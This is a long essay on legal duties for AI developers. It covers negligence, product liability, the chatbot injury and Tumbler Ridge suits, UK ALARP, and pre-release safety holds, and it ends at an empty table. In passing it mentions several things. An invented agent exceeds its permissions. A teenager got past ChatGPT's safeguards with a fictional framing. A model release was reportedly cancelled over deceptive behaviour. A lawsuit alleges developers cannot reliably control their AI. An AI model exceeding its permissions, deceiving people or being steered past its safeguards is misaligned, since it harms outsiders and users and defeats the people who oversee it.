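A developer can be negligent for leaving out a safety fix even if no competitor would have added it. Hand rejected common practice as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful, and a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device. Custom still counts as evidence, so a firm has a good argument that it took care if it matches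 its competitors, though no guarantee of success, and will usually struggle to show care if it does less.

Choi thinks AI developers may need a different rule, the standard of customary care that applies to doctors and lawyers. Under that standard, professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, a member may follow a minority one. Choi says this arguably suits AI better, because methods change quickly and experts disagree about which of them work. He points to ordinary software, where long efforts to define reasonable development practices have produced sharp divisions and little evidence that any approach is safer than the others, so a jury that had to choose between them would be guessing.

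Choi thinks customary care would still be stricter than leaving companies to regulate themselves. Experts would have to testify in court about what the industry does, which would make its practices public. Courts could also impose liability for plainly unacceptable practices, and he suggests listing the worst ones, as cybersecurity bodies have begun to do in their field.

The proposal works best where developers disagree about which method is safest. It is less convincing where a company has found a fault, estimated the cost of a repair and decided against it, because its own engineers have already settled the technical question. Medical customs also come from many practitioners with duties to their own patients, whereas a handful of competing companies would set the custom for the most advanced AI. If all of them released agents that exceeded their permissions in 1 of every 2,000 tasks,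 the company in the example might have no duty to make even Fix A.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

An injured person can also sue under product liability law, which focuses on the product more than the maker's behaviour. Sharkey describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. This kind will rarely matter for software, because every copy is the same. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself. A failure to warn means the maker did not tell people about a risk they could not easily see.

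Most American courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design. The claimant does not usually have to prove that the maker knew about the defect, but evidence of that knowledge helps the claim. An internal test report is good evidence of the risk, and a repair that the company considered but did not make can serve as the alternative design. In the invented example, the engineers' estimate for Fix A would probably be the claimant's best exhibit.

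Failure-to-warn claims depend largely on which risks the maker knew of or should have known of. The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Sharkey concludes that developers who test a model before release and document the work cannot then ignore serious risks that emerge in use.

A warning will not always excuse a bad design, particularly if a safer one was practical. Outsiders never see the warning, but telling business customers about the 1-in-2,000 rate might protect outsiders indirectly if the customers responded by giving the agent fewer permissions.

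All this assumes that an AI system is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts had most often declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Sharkey wants courts to drop the requirement that a product be tangible and to treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Choi doubts that the label makes much difference, since most of product liability now depends on reasonableness. He also worries that focusing on the product lets engineers disclaim responsibility for what happens after release.

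A company's knowledge of a fault matters most for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a claimant who relies on malice must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant meant to cause injury or consciously disregarded other people's safety. The claimant might meet that test if the company knew about the fault and chose to leave it in place, but cannot if the company didn't know about it.

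*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) is the classic example. The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before the car went on sale, and its engineers knew of repairs that would have cost a few dollars per car. A jury awarded $125m in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the sum to $3.5m, which a California appeal court upheld.

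The Pinto case shows that following the Hand formula can create a legal risk for developers. The formula requires a company to compare the cost of a fix with the harm it would prevent, but a jury may read the written comparison as proof that the company put a price on lives. A developer that skipped Fix B after an honest calculation would have a better defence than Ford, whose repairs were cheap. Its lawyers might still prefer that the calculation not be written down, which would make known shortfalls harder for everyone to manage.

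### The duty that California vetoed

California almost put a duty of reasonable care into an AI statute. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100m to train. Choi, writing days before the veto, quotes the bill's central clause, which required a developer's safety protocols to embody a duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant, broadly, mass casualties or at least $500m of damage. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that still posed such a risk.

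Developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law, so the bill would mainly have changed enforcement, by letting the Attorney General sue over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, which left the duty in negligence unchanged. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

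### The chatbot injury suits

Courts are now hearing negligence and product liability claims against AI developers, most of them about chatbots. The claimants' accounts of what companies knew in the cases below are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the developer of the Character.AI app, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She alleged that the founders knew of the dangers before release, because Google, their former employer, had held back an earlier chatbot of theirs partly over safety concerns. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product liability did not apply.

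In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's alleged facts are true, so these rulings did not establish what the company knew. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the company took reasonable care.

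Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, at age 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that they accuse the company of distributing a defective product and failing to warn parents of known dangers. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch ahead of Google. If that is true, the company knew before release that it had left risks untested.

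Other allegations concern what OpenAI learned while Adam was using the product. In the commentary *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, public defender Orlins reports the family's claim that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If a safeguard detects danger but triggers no response, the company could have discovered that weakness from its own records.

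OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argues that he misused the product in breach of its terms and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Thubron). It also said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be writing a character (Orlins). The misuse argument depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and a company that already monitors for messages about self-harm will find it difficult to say that it could not have expected any.

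In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, to be handled together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By late July, the claimants' lawyers expected the number of suits to reach at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge was still approving the claimants' team of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

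The Tumbler Ridge suits raise the question of whether AI developers owe a duty to strangers. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. According to the claims described in *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (Claims Journal, 2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months earlier. The claimants say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she opened another.

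The first seven suits reached a federal court in San Francisco in April 2026. Besides the failure to report, the families alleged that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to seek help, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. By November there were 41 suits, including one by the province itself. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) set out the company's defence:

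- OpenAI concluded in 2025 that the account did not meet its threshold for telling the police.
- It had no duty to warn anyone. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens, but neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
- The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.
- ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service and not a product.
- None of the more than 10,000 messages from the shooter mentioned the school.

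OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also denied that public relations played any part in the decision, in a statement published in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Sam Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to report the account, but an apology is not an admission of legal liability, and OpenAI still denies that it had a duty.

The two kinds of claim could have different outcomes. The failure to report looks like a failure to prevent someone else's crime, and the usual rule for such failures favours OpenAI unless the court finds a special relationship. That rule offers less protection against the design claim, which concerns the responses OpenAI's own product gave the shooter. Employees also allegedly knew about one dangerous user of a system already on the market, which differs from knowing before launch that the system had failed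 a test. The claim of a known shortfall before release would be stronger if the claimants could show that OpenAI knew, when it launched the model, that its process for referring threats to the police was inadequate.

No court had ruled on liability by early December 2026. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the shooting involved the province's police, schools and mental health services, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear that request on 17 December. On 3 December she ordered the public release of the shooter's chat logs with limited redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

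Similar arguments have reached a federal court in Florida, where victims and relatives are suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

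*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated cases, and that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

### When victims cannot prove their case

A duty of care influences a company only if it expects to pay for a breach, and many people harmed by AI will find it hard to win a lawsuit. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses her bank login to a criminal and never learns that the criminal used AI. Even if she found out, she might not know which system was involved.

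The same difficulty arises in the invented example, where each unauthorised act costs an outsider $2,000 on average, too little to justify a lawsuit unless many victims can sue together. Some of these losses will be purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence. If one victim in 20 sues and wins, the company will pay at most $0.5m a year for leaving out Fix A, which costs $1m, so it saves money by breaching its duty.

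A claim can also fail on causation even when the company plainly should have taken the precaution. Fix A removes 60% of unauthorised acts, so the victim of any one of them can argue that Fix A would probably have prevented it. Fix B only halves the chance of the $20bn disaster. If the disaster occurred, the chance that Fix B would have prevented it would be exactly 50%, and a claimant must show that the chance is more than 50%. On the statistics alone, every victim would lose, even if the yearly chance of the disaster was 1 in 1,000 and the company should have spent the $6m. A claimant would need other evidence, such as logs showing that Fix B would have blocked that particular failure.

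Economists' standard remedy for harms that usually escape detection is to increase the award when a claimant wins. If only one victim in 20 succeeds, damages of 20 times the loss would make the company bear the full cost. A company that knew about Fix A and skipped it because few victims would sue might be liable for punitive damages under current rules. Multiplying damages does not help a claimant who cannot prove causation.

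### Harms too large to pay for

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that because a company cannot pay out more than it has, tort law gives it no financial reason to avoid the part of a harm that exceeds its means. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. Suppose the company in the example is worth $1bn and the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year. Without Fix B, it can expect to pay at most $4m a year for ordinary harm and $1m for the disaster. Fix B costs $6m, which is more than this $5m total, so the company will leave it out, although society would gain $13m from it.

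In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that show a risk of something much worse, even if nobody acted maliciously. The award would reflect the catastrophic harm that the developer risked but could not have paid for. In the example, the part of the disaster's harm that the company could not pay for has an expected value of $19m a year. If a smaller accident with the same cause led to a successful lawsuit about once every ten years, an award of $190m each time would make up the difference, and the company would no longer save money by leaving out Fix B.

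The proposal works only if warning accidents happen before the disaster, and some disasters may give no warning. It would also have to satisfy the US Supreme Court, which has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. A $190m punitive award for an accident that did $5m of damage would be 38 times the compensation. The size of the award would also depend on the chance of the disaster, which nobody can measure well.

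Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think advanced AI could conceivably qualify but note that courts are reluctant to add to the list. In the invented example, strict liability would not change the company's decisions about small harms. It would still add Fix A and leave out Fix B, but it would have to pay the remaining $4m a year to the victims. The court would no longer need to decide whether Fix B was worth its cost, because the company would make its own estimate and pay if the estimate was wrong.

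Choi objects that strict liability encourages better safety only if developers know how to reduce the harm at a sensible cost. Otherwise it just penalises them. The objection is weaker when both the shortfall and its repair are known, but it still applies to faults that nobody knows how to fix.

### Judgment after the event

Most viable negligence claims settle before a court decides them. Courts usually decide the rest long after the harm, often years later, and a judgment cannot undo a death. Adam Raine's parents had been in court for a year when the judge approved the lead lawyers, and developers can replace several generations of models in that time.

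Defenders of tort law reply that companies change their behaviour because they expect to be sued. The chatbot cases offer some evidence of this. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raine suit, according to Thubron. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it committed to telling the authorities about credible threats, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, though by then it was also under pressure from the Canadian government. Lawsuits can also uncover information, which Sharkey considers one of their main uses while regulation is still undeveloped. The order to release the Tumbler Ridge logs is an example, though, like OpenAI's changes, it came after people had died.

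Weil suggests that the law should require developers to carry liability insurance, with a higher minimum cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer before release that its risks were acceptable. Because its own money would be at stake, the insurer could ask for more tests, charge less if the company added Fix B, or refuse cover. Insurance would also make more money available to victims than the developer could pay alone.

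An insurer would have no better record of past AI disasters than the developer has, and might respond with very high prices or broad exclusions. American nuclear power is a precedent for insuring rare, very large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents through an industry pool. The Act also caps their liability, at roughly $16bn in recent years, which would not cover the disaster in the example.

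## Reduce the risk until further cost is grossly disproportionate

In the invented example, reasonable care lets the company leave out Fix B because the fix costs more than the harm it prevents. British safety law instead requires whoever creates a risk to take every available precaution, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test, known as ALARP, applies to factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. An AI developer under the same duty would have to justify each known fix it left out.

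### Edwards v National Coal Board

Part of an underground roadway collapsed on a miner named Edwards and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to do better, as the advice charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

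In 1949 the Court of Appeal explained what that proof involved. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner had a defence only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), based its guidance for inspectors on these two passages.

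The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made the standard general by requiring employers to protect their staff and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE, the regulator, treats this as the same test as ALARP. It tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that the test does not simply balance costs against benefits.

Breach of the 1974 Act is a crime, and HSE can also reject a design or stop work on it. Prosecutors do not have to wait for an injury, because the Court of Appeal held in a 1993 case against the Science Museum in London that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger. A developer that knowingly released a dangerous model would therefore be in breach of an ALARP duty from the day of release, even if the model never hurt anyone, whereas nobody could sue it in negligence until harm occurred.

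### The three regions

How much a duty-holder must do also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE (1988) did so, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out a general version in 2001. It sorts risks into three regions and gives rough boundaries for the risk of death.

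| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and review the risk periodically |
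| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty remains |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 workers, far below the limit for workers. Most decisions about serious hazards therefore depend on what is reasonably practicable.

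HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It regards the risk as intolerable if the estimated chance of such an accident is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE designed this limit for single major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different risks.

An AI developer would probably have to start with something like the large-accident limit, because the individual risk figures are poorly suited to a widely used model. If a model exposed everyone in a country of 300 million to a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, it would kill about 300 people a year, even though each person's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. California's SB 53 also uses a figure of 50 people in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how likely such an event may be. HSE's criterion does, though a developer would struggle to show that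 its model met it.

### The disproportion factor

The factor turns the word "gross" into a number. A duty-holder may leave out a measure only if

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor.

A disproportion factor of 1 gives the Hand formula. With a factor of 3, the duty-holder must spend up to $3 to prevent $1 of harm.

No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual starting points, from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry, are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

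HSE raises the factor as the danger grows, mainly because Tucker said that cost should count for less as the risk increases, and because estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise and an error does more damage where more people could die. HSE also wants the judgement to reflect public attitudes to large accidents, since people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each.

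HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, so preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that benefit, even for an accident this bad, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, it might have to spend up to about £9.3m.

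### Where ALARP and reasonable care part

The 1974 Act protects health, safety and welfare, but the agent in the invented example causes financial losses. The example's figures still illustrate how much more ALARP can require than reasonable care does. The table uses a factor of 3.

| Fix | Cost | Harm it prevents in a year | Cost ÷ harm prevented | Does reasonable care require it? | Does ALARP require it? |
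|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | $6m | 0.17 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $6m | $3m | 2 | No | Yes |
| C | $40m | $0.9m | 44 | No | No |

The company must add Fix A and Fix B, which together cost $7m and reduce the harm to outsiders from $4m to $1m a year. With a factor of 2, the company must still add both, though only just, because Fix B costs no more than twice its benefit.

An economist could object that Fix B wastes $3m, since society spends $6m to save $3m. The objection is right if we trust the figures completely and care only about the total. ALARP's defenders don't fully trust the figures, because they expect estimates of harm to be too low at least some of the time. They also think a company that exposes strangers to danger for its own profit should pay something extra to protect them.

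The extra margin also solves a problem with the Hand formula. Once the example included a possible $20bn disaster, the case for Fix B depended on a probability that nobody could measure. With a factor of 3, the company must implement Fix B however small that probability is. But if Fix B cost more, say $12m, the company would again need to estimate a very small probability, because reasonable care would require the fix only if the chance of disaster were above roughly 1 in 1,100, and ALARP only if it were above 1 in 10,000.

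The result can also depend on how the company groups its fixes. HSE tells duty-holders to compare each option with the present situation. All three fixes together cost $47m and prevent $9.9m of harm, a ratio of less than 5. With a factor of 10, the company would have to make all three, although Fix C alone costs far more than 10 times the harm it prevents. Testing each added fix separately, as under the Hand formula, avoids this problem.

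Fix B's price includes the cost of delaying the release, and HSE is strict about which delay costs count. If a safety measure only postpones production, the duty-holder may count the interest on the postponed income and some running costs, but not the income itself. In HSE's example, a company that leaves oil in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still sell that oil later. An AI model loses value as competitors improve, so its developer could fairly argue that a delay would permanently lose some sales, but it would have to show how many.

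### Applying the test to a general-purpose model

British law already applies this standard to some uses of AI. Employers must identify and manage workplace risks, including those from AI, according to the minutes of a January 2026 HSE board meeting (HSE, 2026). That duty falls on the business using the agent. The 1974 Act also imposes duties on companies that design and supply equipment for work, but a developer could argue that a model customers use over the internet is not equipment.

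In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and other safety engineers at the University of York propose a single form of safety argument for both narrow and general-purpose AI systems. They keep established norms of safety engineering, including that effort should be proportionate to risk. Ziosi and colleagues point to two other proposals from 2025, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, which adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to the most advanced AI. Better methods for identifying and measuring risks would give a developer the figures it needs for an ALARP decision, though a developer could use these methods without accepting gross disproportion as its test.

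For high hazards that existing good practice does not fully cover, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) gives a procedure that a developer could follow before release:

1. Review how accidents could happen and what protections are in place.
2. Identify the good practice that is relevant.
3. Follow it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measure would reduce the risk further.
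5. Work out which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and adopt them.

The first step is harder for a general-purpose model than for a chemical plant, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what they build around it. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. HSE asks duty-holders to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, which limits the task but may exclude many of a new model's dangers.

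Most of this difficulty does not arise with known shortfalls. A developer whose tests have found a fault has already identified the hazard and often has a list of possible fixes. It can go almost directly to the fourth and fifth steps and record why it rejected each measure it did not take.

The second step presents a different problem because no regulator has recognised "good practice" for releasing advanced AI models. HSE uses the term to mean standards that it has judged sufficient to satisfy the law, usually after discussion with employers, unions and experts. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems. Where a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow any good practice that does apply, then compare the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles.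 AI developers would often have to make that comparison.

### When outsiders bear the harm

ALARP weighs the financial cost to a company that profits from a release against injuries to strangers who may gain nothing from it. An arrangement can pass a test that adds up everyone's gains and losses and still be plainly unfair to some of them.

HSE bases the upper limit on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, so a large benefit to others does not normally make an unacceptable risk acceptable. Below the limit, the disproportion factor gives extra weight to the harm to outsiders.

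Under HSE's rules, the duty-holder may count only its own costs, so a developer could not count the inconvenience to customers who must wait for a product. If a measure moves a risk onto other people, the duty-holder must subtract the added risk from the benefit. HSE's example is a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes into the street. A developer might similarly shift risk if it stopped its agent from damaging customers' files in a way that made the agent more likely to damage other people's.

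After Fix B, outsiders in the example still lose $1m a year, and the ALARP duty does not require a company that has met it to compensate them. Porter, Habli and colleagues at York have proposed a stronger requirement, which an AI system could fail even if it passes the ALARP test. In a 2023 paper on ethics and AI assurance, they argued that developers should show that a system's benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among everyone it affects.

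### Unknown probabilities

Like the Hand formula, the calculation needs a probability. For the worst AI accidents, a developer could choose a low figure, multiply it by the loss and conclude that almost any safeguard costs too much.

HSE guards against this in several ways. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk. Where it cannot estimate a probability, it constructs credible scenarios, basing them less on the most likely bad outcome and more on the worst possible one as uncertainty grows. Where an accident could harm many people, it gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the chance of failure. It also does not accept a cost-benefit analysis alone as an ALARP case.

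Another HSE rule, which covers uncertain inputs, would be particularly useful for AI. Suppose an input to the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 3. If the cost-benefit ratio is less than 3 times the disproportion factor, HSE does not regard the result as a compelling reason to leave out the measure, unless the duty-holder has already used the most cautious figure. Fix C's cost-benefit ratio is almost 15 times a disproportion factor of 3. The company can therefore reject Fix C if its estimate of the harm is accurate to within a factor of 15, which is probably the case for frequent small losses.

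Probability estimates for a rare disaster can differ by a factor of 100, so a company could reject a safeguard only if its cost looked hundreds of times greater than its benefit. The estimate would then have little influence on the decision, and the company would adopt every safeguard it could identify except the absurdly expensive ones. Some people will welcome that result for catastrophic risks, but it is a policy of strong precaution, and its supporters should defend it as one rather than present it as the result of a calculation.

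### Companies that invested little in safety

A start-up with no safety team might interpret "practicable" relative to its own resources and claim that a fix is impracticable, although a richer rival could install the same fix easily. If regulators accepted that argument, companies would gain by neglecting safety.

HSE inspectors do not consider the duty-holder's size or finances, and they make no allowance for a project that would become unprofitable if the company made it safe. Relevant good practice is the starting point for everyone, and a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from it unless the alternative is at least as effective. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. It also tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter practice merely because a few employers have adopted it.

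A narrower form of the objection still applies. HSE accepts that improving an old plant can cost more than building the same protection into a new one, so an old plant may lawfully remain more dangerous. A developer that ignored a hazard during training could use this reasoning to argue that the cost of retraining the finished model would now be grossly disproportionate, and so benefit from its own neglect.

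Treating each new model as a new plant would remove most of that advantage. HSE expects new installations to meet current good practice from the start, and duty-holders must consider risks while choosing a design. The duty would then cover the developer's decisions during training, and the developer could not wait until the week of release to ask what was practicable. This works only if someone has established what good practice in training is, and nobody with a regulator's authority has yet done so for advanced AI.

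### The British dispute over "grossly"

British lawyers and officials disagree about whether the disproportion should have to be gross. Critics of HSE's approach object that *Edwards* was a civil claim for personal injury and is 25 years older than the 1974 Act, according to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) quotes one UK Supreme Court judge who, in *Baker v Quantum* (2011), called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of a statute. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had urged the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to replace the test, and the Taskforce recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate.

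The Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed the "erosion of the ALARP principle" for steady increases in the cost of designing, building and running nuclear facilities. The UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) gives an example. The nuclear regulator's guidance sets a target for public exposure to radiation from nuclear sites that is less than 1% of the average person's yearly dose from all sources. According to the government, this leads regulators to impose expensive upgrades that don't improve anyone's health.

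In March 2026, the government promised to define gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers and said the change would maintain protection of workers and the public. It planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. HSE is separately reviewing its old guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions (HSE, 2025).

Nuclear power is an imperfect warning for AI, because its regulators have had decades to add requirements, whereas AI developers face few binding ones. The word "grossly" would still matter to a developer deciding whether to fix a known fault. The company in the example would find it much easier to argue that spending $6m to prevent $3m of harm is disproportionate than that it is grossly disproportionate.

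## Hold the release until a set safety standard is met

Below HSE's upper limit, ALARP lets a developer release a system it knows is dangerous if every further fix would cost far too much. The fourth position makes such a limit the main rule, so a developer must not release a system until the system reaches a set level of safety. If the developer cannot afford to reach that level, or does not know how, it must wait.

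### Why cost should not count

The case for holding a release is strongest when nobody could repair the harm afterwards. Compensation cannot reverse deaths, and in the hypothetical example a company worth $1bn could pay only a twentieth of the cost of a $20bn disaster. Protection against such harms has to come before they occur. OpenAI uses a similar idea to choose which dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. One criterion is that people would feel the harm immediately, or that it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

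Supporters also distrust decisions that managers make close to a launch. By then the company has spent the money and promised a date, and it may have heard that a rival is about to launch. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI cut months of testing to about a week because a rival was about to launch. If the rule is to weigh the losses from delay against the harm from release, managers under pressure can raise their estimate of the losses or lower their estimate of the probability of disaster, and nobody can prove them wrong. If the company set a limit a year earlier, before anyone knew which model it would stop, managers must either meet the limit or openly break it.

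A limit also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that its system is safe enough and cannot rely on a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. OpenAI has proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the company wants leading developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough. OpenAI added that it would rather give up building superintelligent AI than risk humanity losing control of its future.

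### The suit to stop development

Holding back a release does not prevent harm that occurs while a developer is still training or testing a model, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Four nonprofits want the courts to stop development as well. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI business) in a California state court on 12 November 2026, as Atkins reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

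The nonprofits want a judge to order the companies to stop developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. They say the companies have broken it by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems, which is close to California's definition of a nuisance. The law lets a court order a company to stop a practice, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna.

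The complaint describes a known shortfall that nobody can yet fix. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, it alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems" and cites their executives' own warnings. Reasonable care and ALARP mostly concern which fixes are worth their cost, so they give less guidance where no fix exists. The fourth position requires the developer to wait until the safety standard is met.

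The obvious condition for ending a hold is that the developer can reliably control its models, but there is no agreed way to demonstrate that, so the hold could become permanent by default. It could also block models that are safer than their predecessors. OpenAI claims, for instance, that GPT-6 Astra respects safety restrictions far more reliably than the model before it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court for a narrower order that would stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

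None of the five companies responded to reporters on the day the nonprofits sued. By early December 2026, no formal answer from the companies or ruling had been reported.

### The duty in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a voluntary version of the duty to hold. It tracks three dangers and sets two thresholds for each.

| Danger | High: the model can... | Critical: the model can... |
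|---|---|---|
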